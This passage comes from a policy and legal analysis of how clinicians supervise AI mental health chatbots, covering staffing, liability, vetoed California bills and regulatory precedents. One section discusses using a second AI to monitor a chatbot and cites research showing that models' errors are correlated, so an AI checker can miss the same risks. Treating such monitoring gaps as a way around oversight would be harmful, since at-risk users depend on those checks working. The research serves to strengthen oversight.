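Capping continuous review could plausibly reduce fatigue, and American rules already limit how many slides one person may screen for cancer in a day. But Scult and colleagues didn't test caps or rotation, and the 30-minute figure they cite comes from a different kind of task. A clinic can collect its own evidence by planting errors throughout the shift. If reviewers catch 85% of them in the first half hour and 60% in the third hour, the clinic has a strong case for shorter sessions.

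Rotation could mean alternating transcript review with phone calls or therapy sessions. It may also preserve skills that clinicians use less when software finds problems for them. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. Before their clinics adopted AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without it. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of those done without it. Other changes over the same months could explain the drop, but it would still be sensible for supervising clinicians to regularly assess some conversations without flags or scores. Moving reviewers between patients has a drawback, however, because someone who knows a patient may notice a change that a stranger would miss.

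### Using a second AI as a checker

A second AI doesn't get tired and can check every conversation. Grow Therapy uses one model to talk with clients and another to monitor for danger as they talk. A separate automated evaluation scores the quality of every conversation. Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in the conversations it flagged as in those it didn't. The flags are therefore a good way to decide which conversations clinicians read first, but this ratio doesn't show how many bad conversations the evaluation missed.

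Results from other AI checkers vary widely. Leading models were only 52% accurate when Hussain and colleagues used them to judge counseling replies, about the same as a coin toss. An early checker in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) was far too lenient: it gave chatbots the top rating, "Best Practice", 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians, and never used the rating "Actively Damaging", which clinicians gave 7% of the time. Four months later, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a checker for the same safety test reached an agreement score of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus. A good checker for suicide risk is therefore possible, but a clinic can't assume the one it buys is good.

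The larger problem with using one AI system to check another is that they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as their capabilities increase. If the chatbot doesn't flag "I won't need Thursday's appointment" as a possible reference to suicide, a checker built on a similar model may miss it too.

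Adding AI judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A common formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation. By this formula, the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found that a single AI judge slightly outperformed a panel in evaluating replies to users with symptoms of psychosis.

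Clinicians and AI may complement each other. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared how AI models and 108 early-career clinicians rated simulated psychiatric interviews. The clinicians tended to see symptoms that weren't there, while the AI models more often marked symptoms as unclear. In a simulation, when two clinicians disagreed, letting an AI or a board-certified supervisor decide was more accurate than picking one of the two clinicians at random.

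A clinic can measure how often a checker catches errors its clinicians miss by giving both the same 60 planted errors. Suppose the clinicians catch 45 and the checker also catches 45. If the checker's mistakes were unrelated to the clinicians', it should catch about 11 of the 15 errors they missed. If it catches only three or four of those 15, it misses most of the same errors they do and adds little protection.

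## Holding license holders accountable for thin staffing

If a clinic plants errors to test its reviewers and they miss a quarter of them, it may need more reviewers or more time for the ones it has. The supervising clinician can rarely provide either, because the operator controls the budget. But the clinician could lose a professional license, which many operators don't have.

A licensing board can discipline a professional for pretending to supervise, but it usually has no power over the employer who set the workload. Regulators and courts can penalize a hospital or nursing home for having too few staff, but the bills proposed in North Carolina would impose no staffing duty on a company licensed to run a chatbot.

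### Supervising in name only

Licensing boards discipline professionals for unprofessional conduct, which in most states includes gross negligence, repeated negligence and poor supervision of people who work under them. A board doesn't have to show that a patient was harmed. It can issue a reprimand, require training, or suspend or revoke the license. In California, it needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than a patient has to meet in a malpractice case.

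The supervision rules describe trainees and assistants, so a board might struggle to apply them to a chatbot. The board could more easily charge the clinician with negligence in their own work, such as agreeing to read 10% of conversations and reading none. A clinician would find it hard to explain a log showing 400 approvals in two hours.

Lending a license is a separate offense. In California, letting someone else use one's license is a misdemeanor, and a physician who helps an unlicensed person practice medicine commits unprofessional conduct. Boards have used rules like these against physicians who take a monthly fee to be the "medical director" of a laser clinic or spa but rarely visit it. A psychologist who is listed on a chatbot's website as its clinical supervisor but never opens a transcript is in much the same position.

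If the chatbot's work amounts to therapy, a board could argue that the company running it is practicing without a license and that the psychologist is helping. The psychologist could reply that a chatbot is not a person and so cannot practice without a license, but the company is a legal person. The board's argument is largely untested. California's AB 1979 should make it easier from January 2027, because it forbids clinics to let AI independently perform licensed functions. Violations count as unprofessional conduct, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026).

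Licensing boards have had little occasion so far to consider thin staffing. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences received only a few complaints about AI in therapy in a year. Its examples were a therapist who used AI for notes after the client had declined, one who accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool, and one who used AI to guide a session. None involved a clinician with too many users to supervise. Boards rely heavily on complaints, and a patient whose message went unread is unlikely to know who was supposed to read it.

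### Is "I was given too many cases" a defense?

Thin staffing is rarely a complete defense. The standard of care doesn't fall because an employer is short of staff, and a clinician who signs an approval is vouching for a judgment they are supposed to have made. The American Psychological Association's ethics code tells psychologists whose employer's demands conflict with the code to make the conflict known and take reasonable steps to resolve it. A psychologist who did so has a much stronger defense before a licensing board than one who cleared the queue without objecting.

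Workload can make more difference to the penalty. In Britain, a court convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor, of gross negligence manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died in 2011 on a day when the hospital was short of staff and its computer system had failed. A professional tribunal suspended Bawa-Garba for a year, but the High Court replaced the suspension with removal from the medical register. The conviction stood, but in 2018 the Court of Appeal restored the suspension, holding that the tribunal could take the hospital's failings into account.

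How the clinician handled the cases they couldn't reach also matters. If a counselor works steadily through a shift and still has 60 flags left, leaving them marked as unread and telling the next shift is honest and shows the operator how large the shortage is. Marking them as reviewed hides the shortage and creates a false record, which boards tend to punish more severely than slowness.

A clinical director has a weaker excuse for thin staffing than a reviewer because the director may have agreed to the supervision ratio. Under the National Association of Social Workers' code, administrators should take reasonable steps to secure enough resources for staff supervision. A director who asked for six more clinicians and got none could cite the request to a licensing board as evidence of taking such steps.

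### SB 903 and the question of who chose the AI

Aldhalimi objects that clinicians are held responsible for systems that someone else chose. California's SB 903, written by state senator Steve Padilla, was meant to address this by dividing responsibility between the professional and the employer. It passed both houses, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

The division changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026) describes the April version. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) describes the June version and the rewrite that followed. GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces the enrolled text, the final version sent to the governor.

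| Version | The professional's responsibility | The employer's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Legal compliance and clinically appropriate use if the employer had not selected or mandated the AI; otherwise only clinically appropriate use | Legal compliance, and telling the professional to comply, if it required and authorized the AI |
| June 8 | The same, except that an employer also relieved the professional by providing the AI or directing its use | Much the same, for AI it required or authorized |
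| July 2 | Compliant and clinically appropriate use by themselves and anyone they supervised, whoever chose the AI | Compliant deployment, and telling the professional to comply, for AI it required or authorized |
| Enrolled, September 4 | As in July, but with protection from discipline for some faults in a required tool | As in July |

The July rewrite was meant to make everyone responsible for their own conduct. It also left employed therapists responsible for complying with the act when using software they had not chosen. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' analysis of that version lists no protection for these therapists. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records only one later amendment, on August 21, so legislators probably added the protection then.

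The protection would have barred discipline under the act if an employer "expressly or effectively" required the use of an AI tool and the violation resulted "solely" from an element of the tool that the professional did not control. For example, if a clinic required a tool that sent treatment plans to patients before anyone could approve them, a board could not have disciplined the psychologist for the lack of approval.

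Thin staffing is harder to fit into this wording. If the tool waited for approval but the clinic assigned the psychologist 200 plans in an afternoon, the workload, not the software, would have prevented proper review. The number of cases is not obviously a "feature, configuration, function, or other element" of the tool, and a board could say that the psychologist's careless approvals contributed to the violation. The case for protection would be clearer if the software approved every plan automatically after 30 seconds. Either way, the clause covered only discipline under this act and would not have stopped a malpractice suit.

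The employer's duty to deploy the AI in compliance was a more promising basis for accountability. The bill required a licensed professional to review and approve AI-generated treatment plans, so an employer that sent its staff far more plans than they could read arguably breached that duty. But the enrolled text set no minimum review time or maximum caseload and did not define adequate review.

Enforcing that duty would also have been difficult. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences did not know who would have jurisdiction over employers. The enrolled bill let the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs settle unclear cases. A board could have sought an injunction against an employer, but the employer had no license to revoke. The California board expected about 150 extra complaints a year about its own license holders and asked for one half-time analyst to handle them, but it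 could not estimate the cost of pursuing employers.

### The arguments over SB 903 and the veto

The California Psychological Association and the state's association of marriage and family therapists, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that AI cannot reliably recognize a crisis or the subtle cues that clinicians learn to notice. They wanted therapy to stay with professionals who answer to a licensing board. The National Union of Healthcare Workers, another co-sponsor, complained to state regulators that Kaiser Permanente was using an automated algorithm to triage mental health patients, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026).

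Opponents worried mainly about screening. TechNet, which represents technology companies, told Jefferson Public Radio that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster. Both sides cited the shortage of clinicians. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, notes that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, and TechNet said that every county has a shortage of behavioral health workers.

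The California Medical Association and California Hospital Association argued in a joint letter, *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), that licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy delivered by AI. That may be true, but the newer part of the bill divided responsibility between a therapist and the employer that bought the software, which licensing law doesn't do.

According to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), the telehealth company Teladoc Health argued that licensed providers should decide which tools suit their patients. This works well for a therapist in private practice, but an employee often doesn't get to choose. Teladoc objected more convincingly to an early version of the bill that banned AI from detecting emotions, since another California law requires chatbots to respond to suicidal thoughts. The July amendment largely met that objection by allowing AI to detect emotions and perform triage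 if a professional reviewed and approved the result.

The same amendment increased the approval workload, because a rule that allows AI triage with approval requires someone to approve every case, while a ban takes no clinician time to supervise. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* quotes Newsom's veto message of September 30, 2026, in which he objected to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval." The Senate had passed the final version 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but overrides are rare.

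Newsom's description of the bill was broadly accurate. The enrolled text let AI give a standard questionnaire, score it and send the result to a clinician without prior approval. It also let AI suggest that a distressed person talk to a professional. But a clinician had to approve any decision about how urgent the person's needs were or what level of care they required.

Suppose a clinic screens 500 people a week and a clinician spends three minutes approving each decision. That takes 25 hours, all the review time one full-time clinician has in the staffing example. At $90 an hour, review costs $4.50 per person, which seems reasonable if it catches someone the software has wrongly put in the routine queue. The delay may be worse than the cost, because people who apply on Friday night could wait until Monday. A narrower bill could let AI move a patient up the queue immediately but require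 approval before it makes anyone wait longer.

Padilla plans to reintroduce the legislation, and the new session opens on December 7, 2026.

### Protection for clinicians who override the AI

Newsom vetoed a related bill, AB 2575, on the same day. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, said in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* that health workers face a "double bind" when AI is wrong, because they take the blame if they follow it and risk retaliation if they override it.

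Under the enrolled text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), an employer could not punish a worker "based solely on" overriding or relying on the AI's output. A company that developed, selected or deployed the AI also could not argue that a clinician's failure to override it broke the chain of causation and ended the company's liability. The company could still present evidence that the clinician was partly at fault.

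The second part would have helped a patient injured by an understaffed service, because the operator could not have escaped liability by blaming the exhausted reviewer who missed the mistake. The first part would have helped less, because clinicians who check carefully are slower, and an employer could say it had dismissed a reviewer for falling behind.

The California Hospital Association feared that the bill would shield clinicians whose overrides harmed patients. This fear seems overstated because the bill preserved clinicians' duty to meet the standard of care. According to Holland & Knight, Newsom considered the "solely" test impractical and thought the labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

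Newsom signed SB 947, which covers employers generally and takes effect in July 2027. It bars employers from disciplining or firing someone based on software output alone. If an operator's software ranks reviewers by speed, a manager will need other evidence before firing the slowest.

### Organizations with a facility license

The conditions of a facility's license can include staffing requirements. Federal rules also require psychiatric hospitals that treat Medicare patients to have enough qualified staff to evaluate patients and provide active treatment. A hospital that breaks these rules can lose its Medicare payments. State regulators can also fine facilities, stop admissions or revoke licenses. California can fine a hospital $15,000 for a first violation of the state's nurse staffing rules and $30,000 for later violations.

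Pharmacy boards license pharmacies as well as pharmacists, a power that mental health boards lack over the companies in their field. In 2024, CVS agreed to pay the Ohio Board of Pharmacy about $1.5 million over problems, including understaffing, at more than 20 stores. The board could act against the company that set the staffing levels, as well as the pharmacists who worked under them.

Patients can sue organizations directly under the doctrine of corporate negligence. It developed from *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), in which a college football player lost part of a leg after staff failed to act on signs that a cast was cutting off circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the hospital, partly because the jury could find that it had too few trained nurses to recognize and report the problem. The court also allowed the jury to consider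 state licensing rules as evidence of what the hospital should have done.

In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court set out four duties a hospital owes its patients. The hospital must use reasonable care to maintain safe facilities and equipment, choose competent physicians, oversee everyone who practices medicine there, and adopt and enforce adequate policies. The patient must also show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the problem that caused the harm. A chatbot operator with hundreds of unanswered flags in its logs would find it hard to deny that knowledge. Not every state has adopted the doctrine in this form.

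Pennsylvania's courts have since extended the doctrine beyond hospitals. *Scampone v. Highland Park Care Center* (2012) concerned a nursing home resident whose estate blamed chronic understaffing for her dehydration and death. The state supreme court held that neither the home nor the company that managed it was automatically exempt from corporate negligence claims, and sent the case back to the trial court to decide what duties each owed. The ruling could matter to telehealth companies that manage a separate professional corporation and decide how many clinicians it can afford.

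A specific staffing rule can make a case much easier to prove. In 2010, a California jury awarded about $677 million against Skilled Healthcare, a nursing home chain, for failing to provide the 3.2 hours of nursing care per resident per day that state law then required. The residents did not have to prove that the shortage had injured each of them. The company later settled for about $63 million. No comparable staffing minimum exists for chatbot supervision.

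Many app companies hold no facility license, so no inspector checks their rosters. Some sell only software, and others work through clinician-owned practices, which are often exempt from clinic licensing. A patient could still sue such a company for corporate negligence. *Shannon v. McNulty* (1998) offers some support, because a Pennsylvania appeals court applied the doctrine to a health insurer whose nurses had advised a pregnant woman by telephone. The insurer had no hospital, but it had taken on directing her care. A court might reason the same way about a company that promises patients that clinicians will answer alerts.

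### What North Carolina would ask of a licensed chatbot

Licensing the chatbot company itself could close this gap if the license included a staffing duty. In the North Carolina General Assembly, state senator Jim Burgin has introduced two bills that would require a license for any chatbot dealing substantially with health information. They are S 624, *AI Chatbots* (2025), and S 963, *AI Chatbots* (May 2026).

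Neither bill sets a staffing requirement. Both would require a licensed company to carry liability insurance, test its chatbot in controlled trials, pay for an annual outside audit, monitor continuously for safety risks and send the state quarterly reports. The company would also have to disclose its "human oversight and intervention protocols", but the bills set no standard for those protocols, so a company could apparently comply by disclosing that no human reads the conversations.

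The most useful provision for an understaffing claim, in a separate part of the bills, would require companies to maintain "reasonably effective" systems to detect emergencies, respond promptly and reduce the danger. If a user wrote about killing themselves and the alert waited eight hours in a queue, the user could argue that the response was not prompt. S 963 would let injured users sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. The company might reply that its chatbot immediately gave a crisis line number, and the bill doesn't specify whether a human has to respond.

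The enforcement provisions also have gaps. Neither licensing part expressly lets the state suspend or revoke a license. Both include a $50,000 penalty, but it does not clearly apply to breaches of the insurance, testing, audit and monitoring duties, apparently because of a drafting mistake. S 963 would also require mental health chatbots to delete users' messages after 30 days, which protects privacy but could destroy the evidence before anyone checked whether a clinician had opened a message. The state's Department of Justice would write detailed rules and could try to cover staffing in them, but a clear statutory duty would be much safer from legal challenge.

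### Done: when a clinician helps design the platform

Prosecutors have already put a clinical leader on trial over how a digital mental health company, Done Global, operated. The company charged patients a monthly fee for online ADHD diagnosis and prescriptions for stimulants such as Adderall. Mondaq's *The Fall Of Done Global* (2026) describes an "auto-refill" feature that let patients get more pills for years without clinical contact. Some refills were for patients who had died. Leaders discouraged or prohibited discharging patients, even after families warned of bipolar disorder or psychosis.

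A federal jury convicted the founder, Ruthia He, and the clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled substances and commit health care fraud. Townhall's *Telehealth Founder Sentenced for Distributing 37 Million Adderall Pills* (2026) cites court documents alleging that the technology, management incentives and clinical protocols "were designed together" to corrupt medical decisions. On July 7, 2026, Ruthia He received six years in prison and Brody two, and each was fined $1 million. *SF Telehealth CEO Gets Six Years In Prison, $1 Million Fine* (Maxwell, 2026) reports allegations that the two took advantage of rules loosened during the COVID-19 pandemic.

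Prosecutors have also charged clinicians who worked on the platform. STL.News' *Dr. Jonathan Decker Convicted in 2 Million Stimulant Pill Scheme* (2026) reported on October 3 that a Michigan jury had convicted Decker, a physician who earned more than $1 million from prescribing through Done. He was the eleventh person convicted in the wider case. Prosecutors said that one patient's mother had warned Decker that Adderall was worsening her child's psychotic symptoms. Decker was awaiting sentencing and planned to appeal.

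Brody's job resembled that of a clinical director who sets a chatbot's rules without seeing individual patients. The conviction shows that a director who helps build an unlawful system can be criminally liable even at that distance from patients. But Done's case differs from that of an understaffed chatbot service in two ways. It involved stimulants, which are controlled substances, and Utah's pilot with Legion Health excludes those. The leaders' state of mind also differs, because under *Ruan v. United States* (2022) prosecutors must prove that a prescriber knew the prescriptions were unauthorized or intended them to be, and a psychologist who does their best with too many flags is at most negligent.

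The two situations become more alike when a clinician knows that no review is taking place. Suppose a psychiatrist signs hundreds of AI-recommended renewals without opening them, and the clinic bills an insurer for the psychiatrist's review. Even if the drugs are ordinary antidepressants, the bills are false, and the psychiatrist and the managers who arranged this could face fraud charges.

### Linking thin staffing to an injury

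Proof that staffing caused harm is essential in a patient's lawsuit but not in most other proceedings.

| Proceeding | Who brings it | Must thin staffing have injured a patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | Licensing board | No; careless or dishonest supervision is enough |
| Facility penalty | Health regulator | No; breaking a staffing condition is usually enough |
| Fraud case | Prosecutor or insurer | No; but someone must have knowingly lied or billed falsely |
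| Corporate negligence | Patient or family | Yes |

In a corporate negligence case over a delayed response, the patient would have to prove five things:

1. The operator owed the patient a duty to provide reasonable staffing.
2. It had fewer clinicians on duty than a reasonable operator would have had for those users at that hour.
3. It knew or should have known about the shortage.
4. The shortage delayed the response. If the detector missed the message, or a clinician opened the flag and misjudged it, this would be hard to show.
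5. With enough staff, someone would probably have reached the patient in time and prevented the injury.

The staffing example with 10,000 users shows how a queueing model could help with the fourth point. Suppose a patient's message raises a flag at 9 p.m., no clinician has opened it by 1 a.m., and the patient then attempts suicide. With one clinician on duty, the chance that a flag waits longer than *t* hours is:

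*ρ × e^(−(μ − λ)t)*

Here *ρ* is the share of time the clinician is busy (97.1%), *μ* is the number of flags the clinician can handle in an hour (4), and *λ* is the number that arrive in an hour (3.89). The probability of waiting more than four hours is about 62%, so a wait this long was normal under the operator's staffing. Two clinicians on duty would open more than 99% of flags within an hour. An expert could reasonably testify that a second clinician would almost certainly have opened this flag before 1 a.m.

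The fifth point would be harder to prove. In the second phase of the Sona study, counselors reached only 42% of the people who triggered an alert. Because that is less than half, the operator could argue that a faster response would probably have failed too. The patient's lawyer would need evidence about this particular patient, such as a record of answering earlier calls or a relative who was home that night. In states that compensate for a lost chance of a better outcome, the 42% figure might be enough for partial damages.

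If the chatbot never raised a flag, a second clinician to review flags would have made no difference. The patient would have to argue that the operator should have had clinicians read every conversation, which would take 80 of them in the same example, or that it should have bought a better detector. The second argument is about the product rather than the staffing.

The most useful evidence is often the operator's own records from before the injury. Rosters and queue logs show how long flags waited. Budget requests show whether managers knew about the delays, and records of changes to the flag threshold may show that they hid the backlog instead of hiring. Patients need a court order to see most of these documents, which is another reason for clinicians to put their concerns in writing.

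### What a clinician can do before something goes wrong

A clinician has the most bargaining power before agreeing to appear as the supervisor. The contract should state:

- how many users and flags the clinician will cover, and what happens when the number rises
- how many paid hours are set aside for review
- who covers nights, weekends and sick leave
- that the clinician can pause the tool or stop new sign-ups when flags go unanswered for too long
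- that the operator will remove the clinician's name from the service as soon as they resign

A pause clause works best when it sets a numerical threshold. "If any urgent flag waits more than 30 minutes, the clinical lead may close the chatbot to new conversations" is much easier to use at 2 a.m. than a general right to raise concerns. While closed, the chatbot should still direct people to a crisis line.

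If the workload becomes unsafe anyway, the clinician should object in writing and include figures: "On Saturday, 41 flags waited more than four hours, and I had time to read 30 of the 300 conversations assigned to me." The objection helps the clinician with a licensing board and gives the operator notice of the problem. A patient may later need to prove that notice under *Thompson*. The clinician should leave out patients' names and keep a copy wherever privacy law and the contract allow.

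A written objection can also count against the clinician who wrote it. A clinician who reports that proper review is impossible and then approves another 5,000 plans has documented that they knew about the problem. After objecting, they should approve only the plans they have read and leave the rest in the queue.

Refusing the work is the last option, and it is safest before a shift begins. Walking out mid-shift may leave patients with nobody to care for them and could lead to a charge of abandonment. Employees can usually resign from a supervising role with notice, but they may lose their jobs for refusing part of the role.

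Texas gives nurses a better choice through a procedure called safe harbor. Before starting an assignment, a nurse who believes in good faith that it would violate their duty to patients can ask in writing for a peer review. The nurse can usually keep working while a committee of nurses decides. In the meantime, the employer may not retaliate, and the nursing board may not discipline the nurse for accepting the assignment. New Mexico has a similar law.

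A psychiatric nurse practitioner in Texas who starts a night shift with 300 unread flags could probably invoke safe harbor if the employer has enough nurses for the law to apply, but a psychologist doing the same job could not. Safe harbor doesn't block a malpractice suit, so the nurse still has to work as carefully as time allows.

Other protections depend on the workplace. California forbids licensed health facilities, such as hospitals, to retaliate against staff who complain about patient safety, and presumes retaliation if the employer punishes them within 120 days of the complaint. Someone who reviews transcripts for an app company may have to rely on general whistleblower laws instead. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and it is harder for a clinician to show that thin staffing is illegal when no law sets a minimum.

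## Choosing a rule for adequate supervision

No American law, bill or published proposal appears to set a minimum ratio of clinicians to users for AI mental health tools. State laws that require review don't define it, and SB 903 would not have either. Utah's prescribing pilots specify how many cases physicians must check but not how many physicians a company needs. Anyone drafting a staffing rule has to borrow from other parts of health care, where regulators have limited how many patients, trainees, operations or laboratory slides one person may handle.

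| Rule | What it measures | Easiest way to evade it | Main cost | Likely enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum ratio | Clinicians per active user | Count staff who mostly do other work | Wages, which rise with each new user | Health department |
| Daily cap on reviews | Cases per reviewer per day | Review fewer cases | More reviewers | Facility inspector or licensing board |
| Response-time standard | Minutes from flag to clinician | Flag fewer conversations | Night and weekend shifts | Health department with access to logs |
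| Phased review | Agreement between the AI and clinicians | Approve without checking | High at first, then much lower | Agency that authorizes the tool |
| Competence-and-authority duty | Training, powers and support | Write policies that nobody follows | Training and records | AI or product safety regulator |
| Named accountable executive | Whether one person took reasonable steps | Appoint someone with no budget | Low until something goes wrong | Agency that licenses the operator |

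### What nurse ratios achieved

California has enforced nurse-to-patient ratios in hospitals since 2004. A nurse may care for up to two patients in intensive care, four in an emergency department, five on a general medical or surgical ward and six on a psychiatric ward. Hospitals must meet these minimum staffing levels at all times, including during meal breaks, and must add nurses when patients are sicker.

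Studies disagree about whether California's nurse staffing law benefited patients. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Linda Aiken and colleagues, 2010) found that nurses in California cared for about one patient fewer than nurses in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. It estimated that matching California's staffing would have cut surgical deaths by 14% in New Jersey and 11% in Pennsylvania. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Andrew Cook and colleagues, 2012) compared California hospitals before and after the law. Staffing rose where it had been low, but the study found no persuasive evidence that patients became safer.

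Queensland, Australia, provides a stronger test. In 2016 the state required 27 public hospitals to average no more than four patients per nurse by day and seven at night on medical and surgical wards. In *Effects of Nurse-to-Patient Ratio Legislation* (2021), Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared these hospitals with 28 that the rule didn't cover. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals under the rule and did not change significantly in the others. The researchers estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice what the extra nurses cost. The state chose which hospitals to include, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

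This is good evidence that a staffing floor can save lives, but it doesn't show where to set one for chatbots. Queensland's researchers could compare wards with four patients per nurse to wards with five or six, but nobody has published a similar comparison of chatbot services with, say, 300 and 700 users per clinician.

### Limits on trainees and operations

California also limits how many trainee therapists one person can supervise. Outside exempt settings such as schools, government agencies and nonprofits, a supervisor can take on up to six associates for individual supervision. Each associate must get at least an hour of individual supervision or two hours of group supervision a week, and more if they see many clients. If each associate sees 20 clients, the supervisor is indirectly responsible for 120 people. That is close to the 125 users each clinician would have in the 10,000-user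 example if clinicians read every conversation. But an associate can notice that something is wrong and call the supervisor, which a chatbot does much less reliably.

Medicare uses payment to limit how many operations an anesthesiologist supervises at once. An anesthesiologist can bill for "medically directing" up to four simultaneous operations while nurse anesthetists or other qualified staff stay with the patients. The anesthesiologist must also examine each patient beforehand, take part in the most demanding parts of the procedure and remain available for emergencies. Covering a fifth operation is legal, but Medicare then pays a much lower rate for all five. A health insurer could pay for AI supervision in the same way. This would need no new licensing system, but it would not apply to services that patients pay for themselves.

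Four operations at once may already be too many for one anesthesiologist to cover. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) compared more than 500,000 operations at 23 American hospitals. Patients died or had serious complications after 5.1% of operations when the anesthesiologist covered one or two at a time, and after 5.8% when the anesthesiologist covered between three and four.

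Part of the danger is that critical moments can coincide. In *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions of Anesthetics*, Richard Epstein and Franklin Dexter (2012) used one hospital's records to estimate how often this would happen. The hospital would have had too few anesthesiologists to cover those moments on 35% of days if each supervised two operating rooms, and on 99% of days if each supervised three. Chatbot flags also arrive in clusters, so a ratio that looks adequate on average can fail on a busy evening.

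### The daily cap on cytology slides

The closest precedent for reading transcripts is reading Pap smears, in which a screener looks through many normal slides for a few abnormal cells. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal exposed laboratories whose overworked screeners were missing cancers, and Congress passed a law on laboratory quality the next year. Under the resulting rules, one person can screen up to 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to do so. Part-time screeners are limited to 12.5 slides an hour. A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each screener, which can be lower, and reassesses it every six months.

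Computer imaging later made slides harder to count. Some systems scan a slide and pick out 22 small areas for the screener, who examines the whole slide only if something seems wrong. In 2010 the FDA told laboratories to count a slide as half if the screener looked only at the selected areas, as one if they examined the whole slide by hand, and as one and a half if they did both. A screener who checks the selected areas on 120 slides and then examines 30 of those in full has a workload of 90 slides (90 × 0.5 + 30 × 1.5).

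A regulator could count chatbot reviews the same way, counting a flagged excerpt as half a case and an excerpt followed by the full transcript as one and a half. The cytology limit allows 4.8 minutes per slide, slightly more than the four minutes per conversation in the staffing example. That legal maximum may be too high even for slides, since an American Society of Cytopathology task force recommended in 2013 that screeners using these systems average no more than 70 a day.

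A cap on daily reviews also doesn't set how much material must be reviewed in total. Laboratories can't meet a cap by leaving slides unread, because each slide belongs to a patient waiting for a result. But a chatbot operator with too few reviewers could keep every clinician under the cap by cutting its sample from 10% of conversations to 2%. A cap is therefore useful only alongside a minimum amount of review.

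### The nursing home rule and the access argument

In May 2024 the federal government set minimum staffing for nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid patients. Each home would have needed a registered nurse on site at all times and 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that this would prevent about 13,000 deaths a year. KFF estimated that only 19% of homes already met the required hours.

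The rule never took full effect. A federal judge in Texas struck down its main provisions in April 2025, holding that CMS had gone beyond what Congress allowed. That July, Congress blocked enforcement until late 2034, and in December CMS repealed the staffing minimums, arguing that they would reduce access to care and burden homes, especially rural and tribal ones. A legislature that wants a ratio for AI tools should therefore put the number in the law or clearly authorize an agency to set one.

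Access to care is a serious concern, because a clinic that can't hire enough staff may close or turn patients away. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Dan Liljenquist of the hospital system Intermountain Health predicted that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035. Strict rules for supervised chatbots could also push people towards general chatbots that no clinician supervises. But unlike a nursing home, which must care for its residents around the clock, a chatbot operator that can't afford enough clinicians can limit what its service does and describe it honestly.

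### Response times, competence and named executives

A response-time standard measures something that matters directly to a patient in crisis, and leaves the operator free to meet it with better software, on-call staff or a shared night team. But operators may focus on meeting the target rather than handling the emergency. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes English ambulance services whose recorded response times bunched suspiciously just below an eight-minute target. A chatbot operator could open every flag within a minute and then do nothing for an hour, or raise the flag threshold so that fewer cases are timed.

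The European Union's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them in that role. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

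These duties address the problem of supervision without authority well, because assigning a reviewer who can only label replies in a spreadsheet would not satisfy them. They do less to ensure that reviewers have enough time. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough hours to do the job, but the act sets no caseload limit or minimum review time.

An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 also postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone uses that the act lists, such as emotion recognition and emergency patient triage. The date is now August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, which would probably include therapy software regulated as a medical device. A simple wellness chatbot may never count as high-risk.

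Naming an accountable executive puts pressure on someone who controls the budget. British financial regulators have used this approach since 2016. They can fine a senior manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration because he had not made sure a supplier was ready. The reasonable-steps test would also suit an executive who launched a chatbot after the clinical director had warned that nobody was available to answer flags at night. But regulators rarely impose such fines, and they do so after the harm has occurred.

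### What Legion's test would prove

Utah starts with close review and relaxes it as evidence accumulates. Legion Health, whose pilot has not started, can move to monthly samples once its AI reaches more than 98% agreement on 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

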